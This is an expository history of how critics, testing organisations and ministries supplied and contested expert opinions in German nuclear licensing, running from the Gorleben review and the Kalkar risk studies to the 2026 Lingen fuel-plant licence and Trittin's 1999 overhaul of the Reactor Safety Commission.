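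The institute began work in spring 1978. Membership fees soon paid for the first scientists, but volunteers did most of the work of setting it up. Its typical product was the counter-study, in which staff reviewed an official or industrial assessment and pointed out its gaps. A small group could do this because it did not have to repeat the whole assessment. A single accident missing from the assessment might be enough to embarrass a ministry. But a counter-study cannot show how safe a plant is overall, since a plant with one badly analysed pipe may still be safer than other plants.

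### The Gorleben review

In November 1976 three federal ministers asked Ernst Albrecht, the Christian Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, to name a site for a large nuclear waste centre. The electricity companies wanted to store spent fuel there, reprocess it to recover the plutonium, and make new fuel. The waste was to go into a salt dome underneath. Albrecht's government chose Gorleben, a village near the East German border, and the companies' joint subsidiary DWK applied for a licence in March 1977.

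Before the formal licensing procedure, the state government wanted to know whether such a centre could be built safely at all. It consulted the Reactor Safety Commission and the federal commission on radiological protection. In response to public unease, it also commissioned a review by 20 critical scientists from several countries, as *The Story of the Gorleben International Review* explains.

Gordon Thompson, who chaired the reviewers' group on hazards, describes the arrangement in *Present Relevance of the Gorleben Hearing* (2003). The reviewers were paid and had a secretariat. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Gorleben international review* documents their written requests for information to the two federal commissions. Objectors in an ordinary licensing procedure had to raise their own money and rely on the documents the applicant had put on display.

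The critics submitted their report in March 1979. On 28 March, the day of the Three Mile Island accident, they began defending it at a hearing before the state government. Five German critics joined the 20 reviewers, facing about 35 scientists who favoured the project. The physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker chaired the hearing, although he was hardly neutral. That June he argued for nuclear power in the weekly *Die Zeit*, and the Öko-Institut responded with a paperback. No lawyers took part. Albrecht attended throughout, with several members of his cabinet.

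Albrecht announced his decision to the state parliament on 16 May. The nuclear industry's association, Deutsches Atomforum, published the German text in *Rede* (1979), its record of the hearing. On most safety questions, Albrecht sided with the project's supporters. He thought that a suitable salt dome would be safe for waste and that engineers could control accidents in the reprocessing plant.

The expert dispute over normal operation can look small or large depending on how the figures are presented. About 25 in every 10,000 Germans died of cancer each year. If everyone living near the centre received the highest permitted dose, the number would rise to 25.01 by the method of a United Nations committee, and to 25.06 by the critics' highest estimate. Albrecht concluded that the scientific dispute lay within this narrow range. In a district of 50,000 people, the increase would mean one additional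 death in 20 years by the committee's method and about one in three years by the critics' estimate. Both figures are upper limits, because most residents would have received a much lower dose.

He was much less satisfied with the stores, which would hold over 95 per cent of the centre's radioactive material. He refused to license DWK's design as it stood and set these conditions:

- The store for incoming spent fuel had to stay cool without relying on machinery or on people doing the right thing.
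- In normal operation, the company could not keep highly radioactive waste in liquid form, and any buffer tanks had to be safe by their nature.
- The company needed a plan for moving material that could spread through the air underground in case of war.

Albrecht then gave a political reason for not building the reprocessing plant. Even if engineers could make it safe, he did not think it right to build it before large parts of the population were convinced that it was necessary and acceptable. He also saw no urgency, because reprocessing would bring its main economic benefit only with breeder reactors, and nobody had yet decided whether to rely on those. He recommended that the federal government drop the plant, store spent fuel for several decades and continue to investigate the salt dome.

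It is hard to say how much of this was due to the critics. Thompson argues that the review had a lasting effect on design. He says that Albrecht rejected densely packed fuel pools, among other features, with the risk of war as a major reason, and that Germany later adopted dry storage in thick-walled casks. Thompson was describing his own group's work, but Albrecht's conditions do concern the hazards that the group had studied. Albrecht also told parliament that the hearing had produced a new finding, that spent fuel could safely remain in storage for decades. This removed the main practical argument for a quick decision on reprocessing.

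Three Mile Island and a large demonstration also put pressure on Albrecht, and the Öko-Institut itself lists both, along with the hearing, as causes of the decision. He had not adopted the critics' outlook. He told parliament that the protest against nuclear power was really a protest against the risks of life itself, and that its passion came from the fear of death.

The critics' review was also limited to the centre that DWK had proposed. The government had invited them only after it had chosen Gorleben, so their review could not correct flaws in the site selection. A paper that the Bundestag published decades later for its commission on nuclear waste criticised the selection for its lack of transparency and of comprehensible criteria.

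The federal research ministry (BMFT) took up the idea of letting both sides speak. In May 1981 it held a two-day public meeting on the Gorleben salt dome in Lüchow, the district's main town. The programme, printed in the ministry's *Zwischenergebnisse zum Salzstock Gorleben* (1981), paired speakers with co-speakers. A geologist from the federal geological institute explained why the government had chosen the salt dome for investigation, and Dr Appel, a geologist from outside the institute, responded.

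### Two risk studies for Kalkar

The dispute over the fast breeder at Kalkar required a more rigorous comparison of the two sides, because each had to produce its own calculations. In 1978 the Bundestag reserved for itself the decision on whether the plant could start up. It also set up a commission of inquiry on future nuclear policy, with members of parliament and outside experts. One of the experts was Günter Altner, a co-founder of the Öko-Institut. On the commission's recommendation, the research minister asked GRS for a risk analysis of the breeder, and a group of critics, the Forschungsgruppe Schneller Brüter (research group on the fast breeder), carried out a parallel study.

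GRS worked with several partners, including the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, which had led development of the German breeder. In 1982, using the approach of the German Risk Study, GRS concluded that the breeder's risk corresponded to that of a pressurised water reactor, within the accuracy of the analysis.

The two groups disagreed mainly about one kind of accident. In an ordinary reactor, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down when the core loses its water. A breeder uses fast neutrons and liquid sodium coolant. If the sodium boils in certain parts of the core, or molten fuel collapses into a denser mass, the power can rise suddenly enough to blow the core apart.

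Both sides thought such an accident conceivable, but GRS considered it very unlikely that the explosion would be strong enough to break through the reactor vessel and the containment. The critics thought the computer models were too uncertain to rule out a more violent explosion, and they did not accept the comparison with a pressurised water reactor.

One assumption can dominate such a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that two teams agree on the reliability of every pump and valve and both expect the core to be destroyed once in a million years. If one team gives the containment a 1 per cent chance of failing and the other gives it 20 per cent, the second team will expect a severe release 20 times as often. Better arithmetic would not have settled the disagreement, because no breeder of this type had ever had such an accident and experiments could reproduce only parts of it.

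The two studies should at least have shown members of parliament which assumption mattered most. In a single official opinion, an uncertain assumption may appear in the middle of a long technical report, where readers can easily miss it. But the members could not judge for themselves how violently molten fuel behaves. The Bundestag had heard the critics, but in December 1982 its new majority of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats lifted the reservation, as GRS's result allowed.

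GRS does not mention the critics' study in the short account of the project in its anniversary brochure. The breeder was complete in 1985 but never began operation, and in March 1991 the research minister, Heinz Riesenhuber, announced the end of the project. That outcome owed more to a conflict between the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia than to the risk studies.

### From donations to government contracts

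In summer 1980, the federal research ministry commissioned the Öko-Institut to examine the remaining risk of light water reactors, the ordinary type that includes Biblis. Hauff had appealed for sceptics' help the year before. The institute accepted this state money less than three years after its founders had promised to live on donations. It opened a second office in Darmstadt for the work and finished the study in 1983, in three volumes with 2,500 pages.

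This contract gave critics time to develop expertise that they could hardly have financed from membership fees. But the ministry that now paid the institute had interests of its own, since it had also ordered GRS's studies and was promoting the breeder.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, many people turned to the institute because they no longer believed the authorities. According to Roose, for example, officials reported falling radiation levels as a general trend but kept quiet when the levels rose again, and they set limits that they soon raised or withdrew. Staff at the institute's Darmstadt office answered questions on a single telephone almost around the clock, although their information was incomplete. Official crisis teams also asked them for advice.

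GRS also answered the public's questions, but people who had distrusted nuclear power for years saw the Öko-Institut's long opposition to it as a qualification. The institute was also campaigning for a nuclear exit, collecting signatures and coordinating local committees. People could accept its advice about milk without sharing its politics, but they could not easily tell the two apart.

The Öko-Institut's reputation brought it more contracts and members. It now advises ministries, the European Union and companies. According to the encyclopaedia article *Öko-Institut*, it had about 210 employees in November 2024 and got most of its money from projects. The supporting association still has about 2,000 members.

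The institute tried to protect its independence when it took money from former opponents. In the mid-1990s it worked for the chemical company Hoechst, which it had fought for years. The contract allowed the institute to go on criticising Hoechst in public, and Hoechst agreed not to use the project for advertising. After another accident at Hoechst's Frankfurt site, the institute's managing director thought his staff had criticised the company even more sharply than usual. Some Hoechst employees wanted to end the project, but the project's supporters replied that ending it would destroy the credibility of both partners.

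An expert who works for a nuclear ministry may not have that freedom, as the confidentiality terms at Brunsbüttel show. A critic who accepts such terms may influence an official decision more than before, but the public may never learn what the critic advised.

BMUKN now lists the Öko-Institut among the experts of the federal and state governments, along with the Physikerbüro Bremen, a smaller office of physicists that also came out of the criticism of nuclear power. A ministry that doubts a TÜV opinion can therefore consult an expert outside the TÜVs and GRS. But the ministry decides when to do so and what to ask, whereas the critics of the 1970s chose their own questions.

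### Michael Sailer and his former allies

Nuclear opponents still disagree about whether the critics changed the system or were changed by it. The argument has often centred on Michael Sailer, a chemist who headed the Öko-Institut's reactor safety work in Darmstadt and later ran the institute.

In 1996, a few days before a large protest against the transport of nuclear waste to Gorleben, the magazine *Focus* printed an interview with Sailer under the headline "Widerstand absurd" ("Resistance absurd"). He said the resistance had absurd consequences because, if protesters kept spent fuel out of Gorleben, the operators would keep sending it to the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in England and La Hague in France. He argued that these plants released far more radioactivity than the transports and that the movement ignored this.

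The citizens' initiative in the Gorleben district felt betrayed. Altner and another founder, Gerd Michelsen, left the institute. Some employees refused to work with Sailer's department or called for a board member to resign. Many had come from the anti-nuclear movement and took the interview as a personal attack. Years later, Altner still insisted that the institute should have explained the protest to the public instead of discrediting it. Sailer's defenders thought that scientific independence included the freedom to criticise citizens' initiatives.

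The quarrel is poor evidence that nuclear critics had sold out, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Sailer's argument was about which option released less radioactivity, and an opponent of nuclear power could make it without contradiction. He also angered the people on whose trust the institute had been built, which is unlikely if he was trying to protect its reputation. His opponents could have disputed the facts, such as how much the protests affected reprocessing, but much of the argument was about loyalty and timing. The 2002 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act later ended reprocessing, as Sailer had wanted.

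The complaints of 2014 were more serious. The Bundestag and the states were setting up a commission to review the law on finding a final repository, and the campaign group .ausgestrahlt assessed the likely members. Its *Mitglieder Atommüll-Kommission* (2014) reports that Sailer had lost trust and esteem among nuclear opponents. He had supported the transports to Gorleben, considered the salt dome there suitable in principle and wanted to leave the waste in the Asse, a former salt mine. By then he also chaired the federal commission on nuclear waste.

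Sailer might have reached those technical positions without any pressure. The group also objected that he had advised the federal government on the repository law, that the Christian Democrats had named him as their expert for a parliamentary hearing on it, and that he was now to help evaluate it. Long-serving TÜVs have the same problem. Critics can acquire the conflicts of interest they used to find in official experts, even if nobody ever asks them to change a result.

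Reinhard Ueberhorst, who had chaired the earlier commission of inquiry on nuclear policy as a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, went further. According to the newsletter Strahlentelex, he compared the new commission's public participation events to a vacuum cleaner, meant to draw in critics and pacify them. He thought the commission had lost trust when it abandoned its original plan to evaluate a bad law.

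This view explains why governments like to have critics on their committees, but it cannot explain everything the critics did there. In 1999, while already advising the federal government on climate policy, the Öko-Institut published a study that contradicted the federal radiological protection commission, which had denied that contaminated transport casks endangered anyone's health. The institute would have had little reason to write the study if it had merely been lending its name to government policy.

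Some critics who worked for ministries also kept their standing. Detlev Appel, the geologist who had responded to the government's speaker in Lüchow in 1981, went on to advise parties, environmental groups, municipalities and ministries. By 2014 he sat on a committee of the federal waste commission that Sailer chaired, yet .ausgestrahlt raised no objection to him. The campaigners evidently judged experts by their conclusions as well as by who had paid them. This is understandable, but it means that an honest expert could lose the campaigners' trust simply by finding Gorleben suitable.

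Critics improved the German expert system by bringing neglected hazards and alternatives into official decisions, most clearly at Gorleben. The government found it harder to gain the critics' public credibility. Ministries could hire Sailer for his knowledge of reactors and waste, but the Gorleben protesters had trusted him partly because he was on their side, and they did not extend that trust to the government that consulted him.

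## Anti-nuclear state governments and federal instructions

From the mid-1980s, politicians who opposed nuclear power ran some of the ministries that appoint the authorised experts. In 1986, after Chernobyl, the Social Democrats resolved to abandon nuclear power. They were in opposition in Bonn, so the resolution did not change federal policy at first, but they governed several states. According to Bundesumweltministerium (2007), the authorities in these states clashed repeatedly with the federal government over how to carry out the Atomic Energy Act.

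The rules on appointing and paying experts mainly guard against an operator who wants a favourable opinion. They do less to constrain a minister who wants a plant closed. Such a minister can choose an expert known for severity, or order another opinion whenever the last one favoured the operator. The operator then has the same doubts about the expert that residents usually have.

### Who decides and who signs

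The states' role in nuclear law rests on Article 87c of the Basic Law, and Article 85 sets out the federation's control over them. When the states carry out most other federal laws, the federation can only check that they act lawfully. In nuclear matters it can also object that a lawful decision is unwise, and the federal minister can issue instructions, normally to the state's minister.

Lawyers distinguish the power to decide the substance of a matter (Sachkompetenz), which belongs to the state until the federation claims it, from the power to act towards outside parties (Wahrnehmungskompetenz), which the state always keeps. Operators and neighbours who object to a decision made under federal instruction therefore sue the state, even if its minister had argued against the decision.

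Under a federal instruction, the state still appoints the TÜV as authorised expert and holds the contract with it. But the federal minister can tell the state what to conclude from the TÜV's opinion, and usually relies on GRS or the Reactor Safety Commission in doing so. A dispute between the federal and state ministers therefore easily becomes a dispute between the advisers each has chosen.

### Kalkar

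The fast breeder at Kalkar stood in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the Social Democrats governed. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, an American case summary for law students, the project had met all licensing requirements before the Chernobyl disaster. The state authority then wanted further expert opinions before continuing the licensing process. The federal environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, responded with an instruction in 1988, and the state took the federation to the Constitutional Court.

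The federal government already had an opinion that suited it, GRS's 1982 risk study, which the federal research minister had ordered. The state wanted opinions from experts it would appoint itself, and outsiders could hardly tell whether it was being careful or playing for time. It had a respectable reason to ask again, because a power surge had destroyed the reactor core at Chernobyl, and GRS and the critics had disagreed about that type of accident at Kalkar. But the state government also no longer wanted the plant, and every month of delay cost the builders money.

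The court ruled for the federation on 22 May 1990. It did not decide whether the breeder needed more expert opinions, because that was a question of substance and the federation had claimed authority over the substance of the case. A federal instruction can cover the steps that prepare a licensing decision as well as the final decision. The power over preparatory steps matters most for experts, because without it a state could keep control of a case by never finishing its investigation.

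The judges set some limits:

- The federal ministry has to warn the state that it is considering an instruction, hear the state's view and take it into account, unless the matter is too urgent. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *X. AG-Fall (Staatsorganisationsrecht)*, a teaching case for law students, derives the duty to give warning from the loyalty that federation and states owe each other.
- The instruction has to be clear. The state must be able to recognise that it has received one and what it is supposed to do.
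- The federation may not order something that would endanger people so gravely that nobody could answer for it.

These limits mostly concern how the federal government treats the state when it issues an instruction. A state cannot argue before the Constitutional Court that an instruction misreads the Atomic Energy Act or rests on a poor expert opinion. If the state's TÜV considers a pipe unsafe, GRS disagrees and the federal minister sides with GRS, the state has to act on GRS's view, and the court will not examine who was right. The state can refuse on safety grounds only in the extreme case covered by the third limit. The judges accepted this because the federal minister answers to the Bundestag for what he orders. A neighbour can still sue over the pipe, but then the state has to defend the decision in court.

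In 1991 the Federal Constitutional Court confirmed the Kalkar ruling in a case about the Konrad mine in Lower Saxony, the planned repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. By then the research minister had abandoned the Kalkar breeder reactor, ten months after the federation won in court, and North Rhine-Westphalia never had to license its operation. A federal minister can win a dispute over one question, but a reactor needs many separate decisions before it can start, and the state ministry prepares all of them, even when it is reluctant.

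### Biblis from both sides

Hesse had similar disputes over Biblis, the plant that GRS had examined for the German Risk Study. Social Democrats and Greens governed the state from 1991 to 1999 and wanted to close the older unit, Biblis A. The federal environment ministers of those years, Töpfer and then Angela Merkel, were Christian Democrats who wanted to keep it running. From 1994 the former GRS director Gerald Hennenhöfer headed the responsible federal department, so even a sound GRS opinion was unlikely to persuade a Green minister in Wiesbaden.

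The parties' roles reversed when a Green, Jürgen Trittin, became federal environment minister in 1998 and a Christian Democrat took over the government of Hesse in 1999. While the federal government was negotiating the nuclear phase-out with the electricity companies, Trittin's ministry talked directly to the operator, RWE, about the safety improvements that Biblis A would need for its remaining years. Hesse challenged these talks in the Constitutional Court, arguing that only the state may deal with an operator. Gille (2002) describes the procedure, a dispute between federation and state, in *The Kernkraftwerk Biblis-A Decision of the Federal Constitutional Court*.

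The court rejected the complaint in February 2002. It held that a federal ministry entitled to take over the substantive decision in a case may also prepare that decision. The ministry may talk to the operator and reach informal understandings with it, but must leave legally binding acts to the state. The dispute was about who may speak to RWE, so the judges had no reason to compare expert opinions on the plant.

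Under the ruling, the federal ministry can question the operator's engineers itself and ask GRS about their answers, so it does not depend on what the state passes on from its TÜV. But a federal minister can also agree on a list of improvements with the operator before the state's expert has commented on them. In this case, a Green federal minister benefited from a power that a Christian Democrat had won against the Social Democrats in 1990.

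After the Fukushima disaster began on 11 March 2011, the federal and Hessian governments both wanted the Biblis reactors off the grid, but the result was legally worse than when they had disagreed. According to Wieland (2014), the federal environment minister met the state nuclear authorities on 15 March and told them to issue shutdown orders. The states insisted that his ministry also supply the reasons. That same morning, Hesse's premier announced that RWE would have to take Biblis A and B off the grid, or keep them off, for a safety review.

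In this case the authority appointed the experts after the decision. Nobody could have examined in four days whether Fukushima had revealed a danger at Biblis that justified an order under section 19 of the Atomic Energy Act. RWE had a valid licence, supported by many years of expert opinions that Hesse itself had commissioned. The Reactor Safety Commission reviewed all German plants for the federal government but did not report until May, when the reactors had been off the grid for two months.

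RWE sued Hesse. In 2013 the state's higher administrative court in Kassel found the order unlawful, because the ministry had not heard RWE beforehand and had not shown that the conditions of section 19 were met. The Federal Administrative Court let the judgment stand. Hesse had seen the risk of a lawsuit, and a paper by the Hessischer Landtag, the state parliament, on the talks of March 2011 has a section on a declaration of liability by the federation. The case warns other states that they may have to defend an order in court even if they took both the decision and its reasons from Berlin.

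### Lingen

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) applied to Lower Saxony for permission to start making hexagonal fuel assemblies at Lingen. The assemblies were for VVER reactors, the Soviet type that Finland and several eastern European countries use. ANF, which belongs to the French company Framatome, would make them under licence from TVEL, a subsidiary of the Russian state company Rosatom. TVEL would also supply some of the machines.

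The state's environment minister, Christian Meyer of the Greens, called business with Rosatom "grundfalsch" (fundamentally wrong), but his ministry granted the licence on 22 July 2026. He explained that the state could not legally prohibit the project because it was acting on the federation's behalf. The federal government supported the project, partly to secure fuel for the eastern European plants, according to *Brennelementefabrik Lingen*, a report in the Berlin daily newspaper taz.

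The Niedersächsisches Umweltministerium's licence, *Änderungsgenehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 1 Atomgesetz* (2026), names one authorised expert, TÜV NORD EnSys, which delivered its safety opinion in April 2025. The company did its own calculations and found that the new steel structures would withstand normal loads and an earthquake. It also found that a drawing and a calculation for one platform did not match, and that welding instructions were missing. It had no objections, provided the ministry imposed the conditions it proposed.

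The ministry adopted these conditions with one exception. TÜV NORD EnSys had asked for changes to radiation monitoring around the plant, including an additional measuring point. The officials thought the existing points at the fence and in the surrounding area were sufficient, and ANF had already made another of the changes. The ministry, led by a Green minister who opposed the project, therefore asked for slightly less than the TÜV did. This is a small piece of evidence against the suspicion that anti-nuclear ministers simply use experts to find obstacles.

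The dispute was about sabotage and espionage, which the TÜV's engineers were not the right experts to judge. Fault tree analysis cannot estimate how often Russia will misuse a welding machine. The federal ministry had the better sources, and the federal and state ministries passed the case back and forth for most of a year.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | State | Sent its draft decision and the TÜV opinion to the federal ministry |
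| 9 February 2026 | Federation | Sent a restricted statement on the security situation and recommended extra conditions |
| 20 April 2026 | State | Sent a new draft that left the overall assessment open |
| 5 May 2026 | Federation | Asked for a complete draft |
| 26 May 2026 | State | Sent a revised draft |
| 29 June 2026 | Federation | Wrote that it saw no situation in which a refusal would be legally secure |

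In its last letter the federal ministry accepted that there were grounds for concern, but argued that conditions could reduce them to a residual risk, a term used in the Constitutional Court's first Kalkar decision. The state followed all the ministry's recommendations except one, a check of the alarm system for accidental chain reactions, which had already taken place.

Eleven of the 25 conditions in the licence concern Russian influence. The most important are these:

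- Staff of TVEL and Rosatom may not enter the plant. Exceptions require a security check by the state ministry and its consent to each visit, and two specially trained ANF employees have to accompany the visitor throughout.
- Nobody who works or has worked for TVEL or Rosatom may hold a responsible position at the plant.
- An outside specialist has to examine the control hardware of the Russian machines and all of their source code for hidden components. ANF may connect the machines to its network only after the authority has accepted the results.
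- ANF has to scan every fuel rod it receives that contains gadolinium, an additive that absorbs neutrons, and two people have to carry out the daily checks of the scanner.
- ANF has to keep in regular contact with the state's domestic intelligence service.

According to a ministry spokesperson in *Moscow-linked nuclear project in Germany gets green light* (Lehner, 2026), the nuclear authority would accompany visitors, but under the licence the escorts are ANF's own employees. ANF evidently also commissions the specialist who examines the source code, although the ministry has to agree to the choice. On the question that worried people most, the authority thus gave up part of the arrangement that normally keeps the operator from choosing its examiner.

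### Was there an instruction?

taz's *Putins Außenposten im Emsland* reported that Meyer had approved the project after a federal instruction. The licence records no formal instruction, only statements and recommendations. The letter of 29 June is an opinion about how a refusal would fare in court. By the standard of 1990, a state must be able to recognise an instruction as one, and it is doubtful whether anyone could have recognised one here.

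Without a federal instruction, Lower Saxony kept its authority over the substance of the decision and was responsible for it. The environmental association BUND and the campaign group .ausgestrahlt make this argument in their joint lawsuit. If the ministry wrongly thought that it had to approve the project, it never used its discretion to refuse, and a court can overturn a licence for that reason.

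The argument has a weakness, because the ministry devoted more than 20 pages of the licence to its discretion, covering risks from theft of nuclear material to cyberattacks and foreign objects in welded rods. It found no reason to refuse approval. On paper, it did use its discretion. But this is hard to reconcile with the minister's public statement that he had no choice, and his critics will no doubt quote him in court.

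Both sides had legal opinions. In 2023 BMU, the federal environment ministry, then under a Green minister, obtained one from the law professor Gerhard Roller that supports the plaintiffs on one point. According to taz, Roller concluded that the security situation gave the authority discretion to refuse the licence. In June 2024 ANF submitted an opinion by two other lawyers on the legal requirements for such a licence. For .ausgestrahlt, the lawyer Michéle John (2024) argued that the state had to refuse the licence because working with Rosatom could endanger Germany's internal and external security. *Stellungnahme und Einwendungen* (Becker, 2024), which BUND commissioned, sets out BUND's objections to the application.

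Roller's conclusion is compatible with the federal ministry's 2026 letter, because an authority can have the discretion to refuse and still find that conditions are enough. Between 2023 and 2026, the federal government changed, and so did the question the ministry emphasised.

BUND filed its suit on 10 September 2026 at the higher administrative court in Lüneburg. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Umstrittenes Energieprojekt*, it also claims serious errors in the environmental assessment. The suit initially stopped ANF from using the licence, so the company asked the ministry to make it immediately enforceable. Meyer meanwhile wrote to the chancellery and the foreign and interior ministries. dpa-AFX's *BUND klagt gegen Atomproduktion für russische Reaktoren* (2026) reports that he told a regional newspaper he had asked whether drone incidents at Leipzig airport had changed their assessment; they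 had not. On 5 October his ministry granted ANF's request, and he criticised the federal government for accepting the project without misgivings.

The court rejected urgent applications by a resident and an environmental association on 11 November. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Eilanträge gegen Brennelementfertigungsanlage in Lingen erfolglos* (2026), the judges made only a summary examination. They did not think the ministry had done too little to contain the risk of manipulation, partly because it had imposed many conditions. The main case is still pending, and the state has to defend a licence that its own minister called politically wrong. On 18 November the plaintiffs submitted their detailed grounds, including the argument about discretion. They also pointed out that the preliminary environmental assessment dated from 2022 and did not reflect the changed security situation.

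### Choosing experts for their answer

A minister has limited ability to get a particular answer by choosing a sympathetic technical expert. TÜV engineers measure a weld in much the same way under a Green minister as under a Christian Democrat, and few other organisations have the staff to assess a whole plant. Choosing a very partisan expert would also be risky, because the operator can sue over a refusal and the authority must then show the court that it investigated thoroughly.

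Ministers have more influence over what they ask and when they stop asking. At Kalkar, North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to continue the investigation, while the federal government thought it already had enough information. A request for another opinion doesn't prove that a minister wants delay, because a careful minister would make the same request. It would help if authorities said in advance which finding would settle the matter. A state that orders a third opinion after two favourable ones would then have to explain what the first two had left open.

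The federal government can issue instructions to stop a state from prolonging a case by seeking ever more expert opinions, but this replaces the state minister's choice of advisers with the federal minister's. In 1990 the court left it to the Bundestag to hold the federal minister to account, and a majority that supports the minister has little reason to look closely at GRS's calculations. Lawsuits by operators and neighbours are a stronger check, as the Hessian government found in 2013, but they come late, and the courts mostly examine whether the authority had good reasons.

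Rival opinions are most useful for forcing the authority to give its reasons. In the Lingen licence, Lower Saxony's environment ministry spent over 50 pages answering objections, including several pages on Russian influence, which ANF's engineers had no cause to discuss. It is less clear whether the critics' opinions changed anything, because the federal ministry, which recommended additional security conditions, had its own reasons for concern.

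The critics also had a disadvantage that better experts could not have removed. They could study the safety report and dispute its assumptions, but the federal assessment of the threat from Russia was restricted, so John and Becker could not answer it. Outsiders could check the TÜV's opinion on the strength of a steel frame much more easily than the assessment on which the decision depended.

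## The 1999 replacement of the Reactor Safety Commission

The federal environment minister appoints the members of the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) and can replace them. Jürgen Trittin, a Green, replaced the members within two months of taking office in 1998 because he thought the commission was too friendly to nuclear power. His opponents accused him of replacing science with politics.

### The commission before 1998

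In the 1950s a German Atomic Commission of 27 prominent people from science, industry and the trade unions, chaired by the minister for atomic affairs, advised the federal government on nuclear research. According to *History*, a web page of the sister commission on radiological protection (SSK), reactor safety got its own panel, the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK), in 1958. The Atomic Commission lasted until 1971, but the RSK went on advising whichever ministry was responsible for reactor safety.

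The RSK's recommendations were formally only advice, but *Trittin legt schon mal vor* (Lindner 1999), an article in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, described them as almost binding and very influential in licensing and in court. After the Wyhl judgment, an RSK recommendation also gave a ministry a convenient way to show a court that it had considered the science.

GRS ran the RSK's secretariat until 1989, and its staff reviewed the current state of knowledge and analysed technical details for the members. In 1981 they did much of the groundwork for the third edition of the guidelines for pressurised water reactors, which the RSK approved that October. The guidelines set the basic safety requirements for the Konvoi reactors, the series that included the last three German plants to close. Because GRS did this work, and Birkhofer chaired the RSK for part of the period, the members could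 easily adopt a GRS judgement that nobody outside GRS had tested.

Lindner wrote that only defenders of nuclear power had sat on the two commissions. He did not list the members, so this claim is hard to check, but Wilhelm Simson, the head of the energy group Viag, publicly accepted that the commissions should admit opponents of nuclear power, which suggests they had none. Lindner also blamed the commissions for Germany's slow adoption of international radiation limits and suspected that they existed mainly to contradict critics.

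### From December to March

Trittin's decision came partly from a quarrel within the new government of Social Democrats and Greens. In December 1998 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder held preliminary talks with the electricity companies about the nuclear exit without Trittin, his environment minister. Shortly afterwards Trittin announced the end of both commissions without consulting the chancellery. Schröder, the companies and the opposition were furious. Lindner thought the decision also reflected the anti-nuclear movement's demand for a wider range of views, but that the chancellor's snubs explained it better.

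On 22 December new statutes replaced the old ones, and the SSK's appeared in the Federal Gazette on 9 January 1999. The economics minister, Werner Müller, wanted the members to be chosen in the talks with the industry due to begin later that month. Simson pre-empted him by proposing that opponents, supporters and "independent experts" each get a third of the seats. Trittin named the new members of both commissions on 11 March. The ministry therefore had no Reactor Safety Commission for eleven weeks. The reactors kept running during that time, and GRS and the TÜVs continued their work.

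### Old and new statutes

The opposition Free Democrats (FDP) challenged the changes in parliament at the end of March, putting twenty questions to the government in *Satzungsänderung bei der Strahlenschutzkommission und bei der Reaktorsicherheitskommission und Neubesetzungen* (Homburger and Flach, 1999). The government's April reply, under the same title (Deutscher Bundestag, 1999), shows how the rules for the RSK had changed.

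| | Joint statute of January 1990 | RSK statute of December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Named specialist fields | The whole range of opinion defensible under the state of science and technology |
| Size | Larger | Smaller, with a guide figure instead of a fixed number |
| Recommendations | The ministry had to publish them in the Federal Gazette | The ministry may publish them there; state authorities receive them with reasons, and others on request |
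| Annual report | Not required | Required |

The government said a smaller commission would work more efficiently and could call in outside experts. The European Nuclear Society's *Reactor Safety Commission* gives 12 as the usual number of members under the new rules, but Trittin appointed 14 to each commission.

The change to the rule on composition mattered most. Under the old rule, an outsider could check whether the commission included, say, a materials scientist. The new rule requires it to cover every defensible opinion, which nobody can check in the same way because someone must first decide which opinions are defensible. In practice the minister does so when he chooses the members. The FDP asked whether all the fields previously represented still had seats. The government replied only that the commissions had sufficient expertise, which suggests that some fields had lost their seats.

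The old rule had a weakness, however. It helped ensure that the commission had expertise in each subject, but specialists from ten different fields could still agree too easily if they had all spent their careers in the same industry and shared the same assumptions about what can go wrong.

The government promised to publish all results promptly and to print those that guided the ministry's decisions in the Federal Gazette. The old statute had required publication, but the new one did not, so a minister could withhold an awkward recommendation without breaking any rule. The change was odd because the minister's supporters had demanded more transparency.

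### Three critics, three supporters

Nuclear Engineering International reported Trittin's own count of the new RSK. He claimed that it had three opponents of nuclear power and three supporters, and that the rest were neutral, which makes eight neutrals out of 14. The magazine named these members:

- **Critics:** Richard Donderer of the Physikerbüro Bremen, and Lothar Hahn and "Wolfgang Thomas" of the Öko-Institut in Darmstadt.
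- **Supporters:** Werner Hartel of the Hamburg electricity company HEW, Wolfgang Hawickhorst of the nuclear services company Gesellschaft für Nuklearservice in Essen, and Wolfgang Thomas of GRS in Garching.

Thomas can hardly have belonged to both camps. The article also says that he and Hartel were the only members of the old commission to keep their seats, so he was almost certainly the GRS employee. The third critic is probably misnamed and may have been Michael Sailer of the Öko-Institut.

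By this count, opponents got fewer seats than Simson had offered them, since a third of 14 is between four and five. But the count depends on how Trittin defined a neutral, and the magazine did not name the eight. The list of supporters also included an employee of GRS, the ministry's own adviser.

The FDP feared that the minister was interfering in scientific work. Homburger and Flach quoted Erwin Lindauer, a former RSK member, who had told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the SSK was now only an instrument of the nuclear exit. But nine of the new SSK's 14 members had belonged to the old one. His criticism would have had more force against the RSK, where twelve of 14 members were new.

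The FDP also objected to the new president of the Federal Office for Radiation Protection, Wolfram König, who had trained as an architect and town planner. The office had nearly 670 staff, and its tasks included running the commissions' secretariats. The government replied that König, a former state secretary, had experience of running a large administration. It did not respond to the complaint that Trittin had ordered the office to delete publications from the internet.

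The charge of party balance was partly fair. A person's opinion on whether Germany should use nuclear power has little bearing on whether they can judge a weld or an emergency cooling system, and by counting supporters and opponents, Trittin encouraged people to see his experts as delegates. His defenders could answer that the old members also had a position on nuclear power, which nobody had counted because they all shared it. The new selection made visible a political choice that professional qualifications had previously hidden, but it gave the public no better way to judge the members' competence.

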